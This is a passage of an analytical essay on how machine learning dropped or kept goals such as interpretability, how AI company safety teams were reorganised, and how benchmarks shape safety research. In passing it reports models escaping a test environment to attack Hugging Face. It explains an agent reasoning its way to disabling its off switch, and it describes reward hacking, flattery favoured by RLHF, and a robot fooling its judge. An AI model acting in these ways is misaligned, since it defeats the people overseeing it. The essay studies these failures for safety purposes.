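The program learns the shape of each $f$ from the data, and a doctor can view each one as a graph. A final score of −2.2 converts to a probability of death of about 10%, roughly the average. A fever above 41.5°C adds about one point, which raises an otherwise average patient's risk from 10% to 23%.

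The model had an AUC of 0.857, better than the 0.843 of logistic regression and slightly better than two methods that produce unreadable models. It had also learned the asthma pattern. In its graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk of death too, probably for the same reason as asthma, and nobody in the original project had noticed. The graph for heart rate had no patients between 40 and 120 beats per minute, because the people compiling the records had entered every normal rate as zero. A doctor can correct such errors once they are visible, but someone still has to examine the graphs and suspect a problem.

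In a 2017 keynote, Caruana said that a model trained on a million patients, even with excellent test scores, would not be safe to use unless a human expert could understand and edit it first. That same year DARPA, which had done much to spread scoring systems by accuracy, began a four-year programme on explainable AI.

The revived goal differed somewhat from Michalski's. He had wanted programs to learn something readable, and Caruana's models still did. But much of the new research accepted an unreadable neural network and tried to explain it afterwards, sometimes by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour. Present-day interpretability research largely follows this second approach. These explanations can be wrong about the network, a risk that doesn't arise when the program applies the same rule that people read.

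### The return of neural networks

Neural networks recovered most fully. They lost ground in the 1990s and early 2000s, but a few groups kept working on them, some with funders willing to wait for results. From 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported a small programme led by Geoffrey Hinton.

The ImageNet contest was the turning point. Nobody entered a deep neural network in 2010 or 2011, and the best error rate in those years was 25.8%. In 2012 the only deep network entered had an error rate of 16.4%, almost ten percentage points better than the next entry. By 2014 nearly every entry was a deep network.

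*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) disputes that the ImageNet win simply showed neural networks were better. In the sixteen months before it, a Swiss group led by Jürgen Schmidhuber had won four computer vision contests with deep networks, with far less effect. Dotan and Milli think ImageNet stood out partly because of its size. Its 2010 edition had about 1.46 million images, compared with fewer than 20,000 in the best-established rival contest. Neural networks typically do best with a lot of data and computing power, while other methods can do better with less. Once researchers took ImageNet as the model of progress, they increasingly judged every method under the conditions that suited neural networks. Companies then built chips and software for neural networks, which widened their lead.

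Dotan and Milli also argue that such conditions carry social values. If progress requires huge datasets and expensive hardware, power moves to the organisations that can afford them, researchers have a reason to collect more personal information, and training uses more energy. Prioritising accuracy also makes interpretability secondary. The pneumonia project had the same kinds of model available but prioritised interpretability over accuracy.

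The argument is more convincing about the years after 2012 than about the contest itself. The organisers had set the task and chosen the measure before anyone entered a deep network. Supporters of older methods had been competing on those terms for two years, so they lost by a standard they had accepted. But the result could not show whether classification accuracy with unlimited data should be the standard for medicine, or for any other use in which people need to know why a program reached its answer.

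### Who changed course after 2012

A more recent study, *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026), shows how individual researchers responded to a shift of this kind. It followed 5,359 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers at the same conferences until 2022. For each year, a language model compared the titles and abstracts of a researcher's new papers with those of the earlier ones. The resulting persistence score, from 0 to 100, averaged about 41.

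Researchers who stuck more closely to their earlier work published more but were cited less. After 2012, ten extra points of persistence were associated with about 0.28 more papers a year and a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower among papers at the same conference. The citation gap was close to zero until 2015, then grew to about 2.8 points by 2022. The decline of unfashionable topics accounted for only about a fifth of the gap, since persistent researchers also had fewer citations than others working on the same topic in the same year. Researchers who had published the most in the past changed their work the least.

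These are modest effects, and Bao and colleagues do not claim to have established their cause. When they matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, the more persistent member of each pair published about 0.84 more papers a year, but the difference in citations was too small to distinguish from chance. Many people also dropped out of the data because they stopped publishing at the two conferences, and they tended to be more junior, with fewer papers and citations.

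The main difficulty for the third premise is that the study measures the topics and methods of papers, not their authors' goals. A researcher who had always wanted computers to understand language and switched to neural networks in 2014 would count as having changed direction, and so would one who gave up on language to work on whatever was popular. The study does show that established researchers could stay with older work without losing their place at the main conferences, although fewer people cited them over time.

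### Did the goals fail on their merits?

Perhaps the field dropped some goals because the work was not succeeding. Dietterich, who attended the 1980 workshop as a student, makes the best case for this in his 2003 paper. He distinguishes two ways to build a program that diagnoses patients. A direct method learns to go straight from symptoms to a diagnosis. A declarative method learns general facts, such as which symptoms each disease tends to cause, and then reasons from them. The declarative method is closer to what the founders of AI had in mind, but researchers usually preferred the direct one.

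They had several good reasons to prefer direct methods. A declarative method has to assume how all the facts fit together, and because these assumptions are always wrong to some extent, its conclusions may be worse than those of a direct method. It also needs time to reason before each answer, and it has to explain the symptoms themselves when the user only wants the diagnosis.

The amount of data needed is another obstacle. With $n$ yes-or-no findings there are $2^n$ possible patients. A rule can classify each of them as ill or well, so there are $2^{2^n}$ possible rules. Valiant's formula gives the number of examples that are enough to choose reliably from a list of $H$ rules, and in this case $\ln H = 2^n \ln 2$. With an error rate and a failure probability of 5% each, the formula gives about 14,000 examples for ten findings and about 14.5 million for twenty. The languages AI researchers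 used to write down general knowledge are far more expressive than these rules. Nobody had that much data in the 1990s, so researchers had to restrict their programs to simpler kinds of rule.

Programs that reasoned by strict logic did badly with learned knowledge, which always contains errors, because they committed to one conclusion at each step. A speech recogniser that works this way, choosing the most likely word at each moment, does significantly worse than one that keeps several possible sentences and weighs their probabilities.

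This makes it unlikely that fashion alone displaced the older goals. But Dietterich also lists what declarative methods did better. Some learned faster or needed far less experience. Users could change the goal without retraining the program, and people could understand and check it much more easily. He suggests that these advantages counted for little because researchers built nearly every learning program for a single task. General knowledge helps when a program has to use it for several purposes, which the field seldom tested. He also says the field's focus on overall performance naturally favoured programs whose performance researchers could measure directly.

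"Failed on its merits" can mean that a method failed at its own purpose or that it did poorly by some other measure. Explanation-based learning was meant to speed up planning programs but could make them slower, so it failed at its own purpose. Readable models sometimes scored lower on accuracy, but accuracy was never the reason for wanting them.

### What let a goal survive

Comprehensibility survived in the pneumonia project because the doctors, who were responsible for the patients, needed it and could refuse a model that lacked it, even one with a higher AUC. Academic researchers who classified the Irvine datasets had no such users to satisfy. Psychologists were the only users who needed machine learning to model human learning, and they did not fund it.

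Funding and venues outside the field also helped some lines of work survive. Language and vision researchers could turn to their own communities, and neural network researchers had a few patient backers. Having a separate community did more to keep a line of work going than to maintain its influence, as the cognitive systems researchers found. It did not always preserve the original aim, since language and vision specialists took up the same simple classification tasks as everyone else.

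Neural networks regained influence by outperforming other methods on a measure that their opponents already accepted. They could do this because they were a method, and a method can succeed at whatever task the field values. A goal needs its own measure, and that measure has to be easy enough to use routinely. Michie's ultra-strong criterion was clear enough to test in 1988, but testing it required human subjects, and researchers could score accuracy without them.

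Finally, somebody had to keep working on the goal while it was out of favour. Caruana was still describing the asthma rule to audiences more than twenty years after the project found it. Judging by the researchers Bao and colleagues followed, people with established careers could usually keep going, while junior researchers with few publications were the most likely to drop out.

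## What has happened to safety teams inside AI companies

The fourth premise of the argument about AI safety is that AI is going through another shift like that of the 1990s, driven this time by demand for capability. If so, safety teams inside AI companies should be losing ground. They depend on their employers for salaries, computing power and access to unreleased models, and they lack the patient outside backers who kept neural network research going when it was out of favour.

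### OpenAI's succession of teams

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. It gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to then. Ten months later, in May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left, and OpenAI folded the remaining members into its broader research (Fortune, 2024). *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) covered Leike's public complaint about the company's priorities. Leike also wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

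The researchers who stayed lost their own team and were absorbed into the rest of the company. Leike migrated to Anthropic, where he took up similar research the same month.

In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Its head, Miles Brundage, left. He said that the company's new chief economist would take over part of the work, but did not specify what the other staff would do. Brundage had had difficulty publishing some of his research, and Fortune (2024) pointed out that he was not the first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had once criticised a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Absorption can therefore begin while a team still exists,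 if its members cannot freely publish their findings.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized". He thought the turning point was November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, soon had to take him back, and lost three members who cared about AGI safety. He acknowledged that he had not seen what happened behind the scenes. But if he is right about the staff, they were displaced too, since OpenAI still named safety as a goal while giving it less weight.

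A third team, Mission Alignment, ended in early 2026. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports OpenAI's confirmation that it had given the members other roles. Their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left by August. This could be absorption or simply closure, depending on whether the members' new jobs still involve safety.

### The dispute over Preparedness

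OpenAI reorganised its remaining safety work in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, under her new title of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run the safety systems group for two years, was leaving. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

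That summer, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether new models could contribute to catastrophes, such as biological or cyber attacks, and designed safeguards against them.

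An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the claim and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) points out that the Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Both the newspaper and OpenAI say that different senior people are responsible for biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI adds that they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Much of the dispute is therefore over whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

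OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, justified the change by saying it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. There is a good argument for integration. The newsletter Obsolete cites an earlier Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. A separate team that receives a nearly finished model a few days before release can do little except describe its faults. Researchers who work alongside the developers can find a fault during training, while there is still time to change the data or the method.

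Critics worry about independence because, under the new structure, a researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release answers to an executive who is also responsible for research progress. Constantin's original article added that no single team now had the whole picture, although Jain may have it if everyone reports to her. In the pneumonia project of the 1990s, doctors could refuse a model they did not understand. Closer integration does not give OpenAI's safety researchers that power, although it does give them more chances to improve a model.

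Outsiders cannot easily check how such arrangements work in practice. The newsletter Obsolete reported that OpenAI had earlier changed the leadership of Preparedness without announcing it. The company said a group under Sandhini Agarwal had been deciding for two months which safeguards were necessary. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside OpenAI, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

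The July merger is a clear case of absorption, since it gave safety and research one leader. The change to Preparedness is at most absorption. Neither change amounts to exclusion, because Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job, and nobody at OpenAI has said that catastrophic risk is outside the company's subject.

### Google's move in the other direction

Google made the same argument for integration as OpenAI. In 2024, it moved the Responsible AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to its *Building for our AI future*.

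In August 2026 Google moved a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, its lobbying and public policy division. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's report on the move, which was based on an internal email. The team tests whether Google's models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and that they would know less about what the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, were building. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports similar fears, including that the team would be less able to detect threats.

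The complaints at the two companies are compatible, because a safety team needs both access to models and freedom to report unwelcome results. Critics of OpenAI think its safety staff are too close to the people building models. OpenAI's arrangement gives those staff access but reduces their independence somewhat. Google's staff fear being too far away. They expect to lose some access and some independence, because global affairs does not build models and has its own interest in how the company looks to governments.

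This case is closest to migration, since the work continues in another part of the institution. Researchers who migrate usually leave to keep their independence, but Google moved these researchers over their objections. Some of the staff asked to move to research groups instead. The case is also partly one of exclusion, because Google still funds the work but no longer places it in its main AI research organisation.

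### Capability teams break up too

Companies also close teams that have nothing to do with safety. DeepMind's AlphaFold team built a program that predicts proteins' three-dimensional structures, and two of the program's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In the summer of 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the team. Randolph writes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that some members left the company, while others joined different Google projects or Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery. DeepMind said many of these moves had happened more than a year earlier.

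The reorganisation also changed DeepMind's leadership. Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* announced that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that losing him as chief executive without a replacement meant the rest of Google was partly absorbing the lab. At OpenAI, Altman had asked staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and the company closed its video app, Sora. These capability projects lost their independence or funding in the same period as the safety teams.

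A list of closed safety teams is weak evidence by itself that companies are biased against safety. Suppose a company dissolves or merges a third of its teams every year, choosing them at random. Each team has a $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%, chance of lasting three years, so a company that starts with five safety teams will probably have only one or two left. To show that safety teams do worse than others, someone would have to compare them with capability teams at the same companies, and the companies do not publish the figures.

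But DeepMind moved on from AlphaFold after John Moult had said in 2020 that it had "largely solved" its problem, whereas OpenAI closed Superalignment with more than three of its four years left and its problem unsolved. DeepMind had chosen a problem with a blind test, co-founded by Moult, in which programs predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet released. Moult was not surprised that DeepMind moved on.

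An AlphaFold researcher who moves to another DeepMind project probably still works on making AI systems more capable, as the company wants. But when a safety researcher moves to a general research group, the company may lose some of its safety work, even though its headcount stays the same.

### Anthropic's changing commitments

The clearest loss at Anthropic was its commitment to pause training if a model became dangerous before adequate protections were ready. Anthropic made this commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which linked the development of stronger models to progress in safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a third major version. Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute later counted Anthropic among the companies that had weakened or dropped such pledges. Anthropic (2026) lists four further revisions by July 8.

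Anthropic now also sets safety goals with target dates. One, set on February 19, was to develop an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early. This work is useful, and a dated goal is easier to check than a vague promise. But if Anthropic misses such a goal, it only finishes late, whereas its original commitment could have required it to stop training.

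The policy change is best described as displacement. Anthropic weakened a promise that could have made it fall behind its competitors, but it did not reject the aim of safe development. Its chief executive describes the same pressure in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), warning that commercial incentives can lead to a "race to the bottom" that makes the risks of AI worse.

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction in November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic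 announced it less than two weeks after going public on November 19, when it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They come from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models, and Anthropic had already moved dozens of their colleagues indefinitely. This is direct evidence against the idea that rewards inside AI companies always pull people from safety towards capability. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

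The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the following medians:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
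| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

A single six-week delay has so little effect in this model largely because Anthropic's other research continues. Amodei expects that research to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new AI model. The estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first one is slightly too low.

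They also measure only how much later powerful AI would arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if powerful AI arrives on almost the same date. The staff transfer could matter more than the delay, since those employees can keep working on safety after January.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the strategy behind these measures. Anthropic hopes that rivals will copy its good practices, and Amodei says rivals often do when job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of those practices. Mowshowitz agrees that this happens but objects that Anthropic also encourages rivals to race by building ever stronger models, and that even its best practices are inadequate.

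### The employees' letter

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Their main request, quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, was that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, two other Anthropic founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Fortune (2026).

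People who run capability research at leading companies were therefore asking for a way to slow it down. In the 1960s and 1970s, by contrast, the leaders of AI opposed work on neural networks. No comparable group at today's AI companies publicly claims that safety research is worthless or belongs to another field.

The signatories turned to governments partly because their employers face a situation that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that they all slow down. But each has a reason to race whatever the others do, because it loses customers if it slows down while its rivals race, and it can gain customers if it races while they slow down. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to pause training its own models, and Altman said afterward that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

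Signing a letter requires much less sacrifice than delaying a model, so signers may be willing to give up less than the number of signatures suggests. The signatures are still evidence that safety has supporters outside the safety teams. If a company closes one of those teams, other employees may still raise the same concerns, and some have the authority to act on them.

### Numbers and shares

Reorganisations do not show whether safety research is growing, and there is no agreed count of safety researchers, papers or spending across the field. Any count depends partly on the definition of safety. One that includes work on bias and privacy will be much higher than one limited to catastrophic risks. Merging teams also makes counting harder. If an OpenAI researcher spends half the week reducing false answers and half looking for deception, a careful observer could count that person as one safety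 researcher, half of one or none. Amodei says that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but does not give a percentage.

Even an exact headcount could mislead. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 technical staff, 50 of whom work on safety. The safety staff grow by 34% a year and the whole technical staff by 60%:

| | Technical staff | Safety staff | Safety share |
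|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| After one year | 1,600 | 67 | 4.2% |
| After two years | 2,560 | 90 | 3.5% |
| After three years | 4,096 | 120 | 2.9% |

The company can truthfully announce that it has more than doubled its safety staff. A critic can reply, just as truthfully, that safety's share of the staff has fallen by about two fifths. If safety staff grow at a yearly rate $g_s$ and all technical staff at a rate $g_n$, then an initial share $s_0$ becomes, after $t$ years,

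$$s_t = s_0\left(\frac{1+g_s}{1+g_n}\right)^t$$

The safety share falls whenever $g_s$ is smaller than $g_n$, however fast the safety staff grows. Transferring people can reverse this quickly. If the company moves 100 people from capability to safety after the third year, it will have 220 safety staff, or 5.4% of the total. Anthropic is making a transfer on a similar scale.

Computing power can follow the same pattern. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that would not grow with later purchases. If OpenAI had secured 100 units, the team would get 20, or five a year for four years. If the company used 50 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, the team's share would fall from 10% in the first year to 1.25% in the fourth, even if OpenAI kept its promise in full.

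Whether the number of safety staff or their share of the company matters more depends on the work. A reliable method for detecting deception would help equally in a company of 1,000 people or 4,000, so that kind of research mainly needs enough people. But the testing workload grows with the number of models and their capabilities. If capability staff produce four times as many models and the safety staff have only doubled, each model gets about half as much attention as before.

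OpenAI has repeatedly absorbed its safety teams into research, Google has moved one away from research, and Anthropic has weakened a promise but moved people and computing time towards safety. The common account of the 1990s would predict a more uniform result, with safety teams shrinking as the rewards for capability grow. The fourth premise is right that commercial competition puts pressure on safety work, but wrong if it means that the pressure has one inevitable result, because company leaders chose each of these changes. They can also reverse the decisions that favour safety. Anthropic revised its earlier commitment to pause, and unless a law requires otherwise, it can end its waiting period or move its engineers back.

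## How the demand for measurable results changes safety research

Company leaders decide how many people work on safety, but researchers also shape the field by choosing problems on which they can show progress. When machine learning researchers adopted shared scores around 1990, work on classification displaced work on goals that were harder to score, although nobody had argued against those goals. Safety research began with almost nothing that could be scored. Over the past ten years it has gained experiments, benchmarks and rankings, and safety researchers disagree about how much of the original subject is left.

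### From ideal agents to experiments

In the 2000s and early 2010s, much of the research on dangers from advanced AI was closer to philosophy and mathematics than to engineering. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studied idealised agents, which always choose the action with the highest expected value. Researchers could prove things about these agents even though nobody could build one.

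One problem was that an agent could have a reason to disable its off switch. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 and an early shutdown at 0, and expects a 30% chance that someone will press the switch. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Disabling it subtracts 1 but guarantees that the agent finishes, which gives 10 − 1 = 9. The agent therefore disables the switch, even if it has no fear of death.

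MIRI's researchers worked through several repairs that give shutdown some value too, but did not find a satisfactory one. If shutdown is worth 12, the agent will try to get someone to press the switch. If it is worth exactly 10, the agent leaves the switch alone but has no reason to fix it when it breaks.

The argument was so general that it was hard to test. Learning programs of the time did not plan in this way and had no information about an off switch. A critic could look for a mistake in the reasoning but could not run an experiment that would count against it.

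*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) recast the subject for machine learning researchers. Its six authors included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, who soon afterwards led the early work on training from human feedback. They wanted problems "ready for experimentation today". They concentrated on accidents, in which designers have one task in mind but the system they deploy does something harmful that they did not expect. A cleaning robot illustrates the five problems they chose:

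| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because going around it takes longer |
| Reward hacking | Cover up a mess so that its camera no longer detects one |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a phone with the sweet wrappers, because nobody has time to check every item |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Clean a factory by methods that were safe only in an office |

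The vase example illustrates an older theoretical argument, quoted in *Safetywashing*, that a system optimising a few variables will often push the others to extreme values, some of which people may care about. The robot's score depends on dust but not on vases. Researchers could now build this situation in a simple computer game. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one from the AI Safety Gridworlds collection, in which a program has to get from one place to another without changing its surroundings irreversibly. Two groups with different methods could test them on the same game and compare results.

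The off switch was not among the five problems, although the gridworlds later included a version of it. The agenda also contained little about the people around a system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five definitions with real failures and looked for what the definitions missed. A theory of mistakes in the design process will not help much if, for example, a hospital buys a sound program and uses it on the wrong patients.

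### Training from human feedback

In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person repeatedly watched two short clips and picked the better one, because nobody knew how to write a formula for a good backflip. About 900 choices were enough, and making them took less than an hour.

OpenAI later used the same idea to train language models. It added a first stage, in which the model learned to imitate good answers written by people. People then ranked the model's own answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model on those rankings and used its scores to train the language model in the final stage.

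The reward model gives each answer a score $r$. It predicts that a person will prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If $A$ scores 1.2 and $B$ scores 0.2, the predicted chance that the person picks $A$ is 73%. If the person picks $B$ instead, training lowers the score of $A$ and raises that of $B$.

During the final adjustment, the language model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score of each answer $y$ to a request $x$:

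$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives this answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability before the adjustment, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2 and people like flattery. A flattering answer scores 3 but has become 20 times as likely as before, so it loses 0.2 × ln 20 = 0.6 and ends up with 2.4. A blunt, correct answer scores 2 and has no penalty because it is as likely as before, so training will continue to favour the flattering answer.

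The researchers had seen this weakness in 2017, when they wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, where it only appeared to grasp the object, and the person judging the clips approved.

However, what people approve of is close to what a company can sell, and OpenAI used human preferences to train InstructGPT and then ChatGPT. *Safetywashing* describes the criticism that this is "business alignment", because the preferences mostly concern tasks such as summarising, copy-editing and completing code.

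Capability research thus absorbed a method from safety research. Safety also benefited, because the method made models better at following instructions and refusing some harmful requests. But a method that relies on people to pick the better answer cannot by itself supervise systems whose work people cannot judge. OpenAI gave this as a reason for setting up the Superalignment team in 2023.

### Testing safety scores against capability

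If a safety method also improves the product, someone has to work out how much of a higher safety score comes from general ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika had asked researchers to report this in 2022. Two years later, with Richard Ren and others, they turned the request into a calculation in *Safetywashing*:

1. Collect many models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks. The study used twelve, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and 26 chat models.
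2. Rescale each benchmark so that its average is 0 and its spread is 1.
3. Find the weighted sum of the benchmarks along which the models differ most, a technique called principal component analysis. Each model's value on this sum is its capability score. One such score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models.
4. Rank the models by capability score and by a safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

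A small example uses five invented models and two capability benchmarks. When there are only two benchmarks and they are positively correlated, the technique gives them equal weight, so the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by $\sqrt{2}$.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −2.0 | 30 | 70 |
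| B | 50 | 50 | 0.0 | 45 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 30 | −0.5 | 40 | 80 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 0.5 | 60 | 40 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 2.0 | 55 | 75 |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. To compare two rankings of $n$ models, the researchers use Spearman's correlation, in which $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The capability order, from worst to best, is A, C, B, D, E, and the truthfulness order is A, C, B, E, D. Only D and E differ in position, so $\sum d^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$, or 90%. The jailbreak resistance order is D, B, A, E, C, which gives $\sum d^2 = 24$ and a correlation with capability of −20%. Five models are too few for a real study, since a random order would reach 90% about once in 24 attempts.

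The real results varied widely. These are some of them, all scored so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
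| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting jailbreaks found by a computer search | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues, who counted any correlation below 40% as low, found that capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. About half the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. A developer could therefore raise scores on those benchmarks by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research.

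The top row has the worst implications because researchers used QuALITY in experiments on scalable oversight, one of the five problems from 2016. Because the benchmark mostly measures reading ability, a method could look like progress in oversight when it only helped a model read better. Ren and colleagues also report that people increasingly used "scalable oversight" for methods that improve performance in mathematics. This closely resembles the 1990s, when researchers in language and vision turned rich problems into simple ones they could score.

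A better choice of measure can sometimes prevent this. A model is calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often use the Brier score, for which lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence $c$ and is right a share $a$ of the time, a simple version is

$$(a-c)^2 + a(1-a)$$

A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 80% of the time is overconfident, but it gets a better (lower) score of 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17 because the second term rewards accuracy. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based only on the first term, which captures calibration error, had 20.1%.

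### What a correlation can show

A high correlation means that, among existing models, the more capable ones also score higher on the safety benchmark. The benchmark can still show a safety gain if, for example, a new method raises one model's truthfulness from 50 to 60 without changing its knowledge and maths scores. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can control for capability in this way, but they doubt that people will keep doing so once a benchmark becomes popular. Google DeepMind, for example, had reported part of a bias benchmark as a safety result, although that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability and the benchmark's creators had included it only for comparison.

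The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training. Safety scores would then rise with capability even if capability did nothing for safety, so the correlation does not show that bigger models will solve safety problems by themselves.

A low correlation with capabilities does not guarantee that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation near zero. The strongly negative correlation for biological weapons follows almost directly from the scoring, which deducts points for knowledge. The sycophancy result is more informative, because the scoring did not guarantee that more capable models would agree with their users more. Models without chat training had almost the same correlation, which suggests that training from human feedback is not the main cause.

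*Safetywashing* recommends working on problems that persist or get worse as models grow, rather than those that larger models will solve anyway. This advice is sensible as long as researchers can measure the problem. The study did not cover transparency, because the area had no well-established benchmarks.

### Interpretability's change of plan

Interpretability researchers originally wanted to reverse-engineer neural networks, much as an engineer might take apart an unfamiliar machine to find out how it works.

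Single neurons seemed to be a poor place to start. In one image network, the same neuron responded to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore built sparse autoencoders, extra networks that try to express a layer's activity $x$ as a sum of a few simpler features:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern of activity across the neurons, and $f_i$ measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training penalises both errors in the sum and the use of too many features at once. Ideally, one feature stands for cats and another for cars. But the sum is only approximate, and the part it leaves out may affect the model's answer.

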